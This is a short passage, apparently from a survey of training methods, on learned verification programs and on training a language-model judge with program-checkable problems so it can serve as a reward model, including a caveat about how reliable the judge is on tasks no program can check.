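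Programs can also be learned, as in the GRACE system of Sapora and colleagues, where expert demonstrations determine what the program contains and an engineer can still read it.

A hand-written check can also be used to train the judge instead of the generator. Aggarwal and colleagues first train a language model to compare answers, using problems where a program can check its verdicts. They then use this judge as the reward for a second model, including on tasks that no program can check. They report that this works better than a standard reward model or a rule-based verifier, and that a judge trained on the generator's own answers does better than a larger model given only instructions. Because the program can check the judge only on problems with known answers, the judge's reliability on an essay or a medical reply depends on how well that training carries over.
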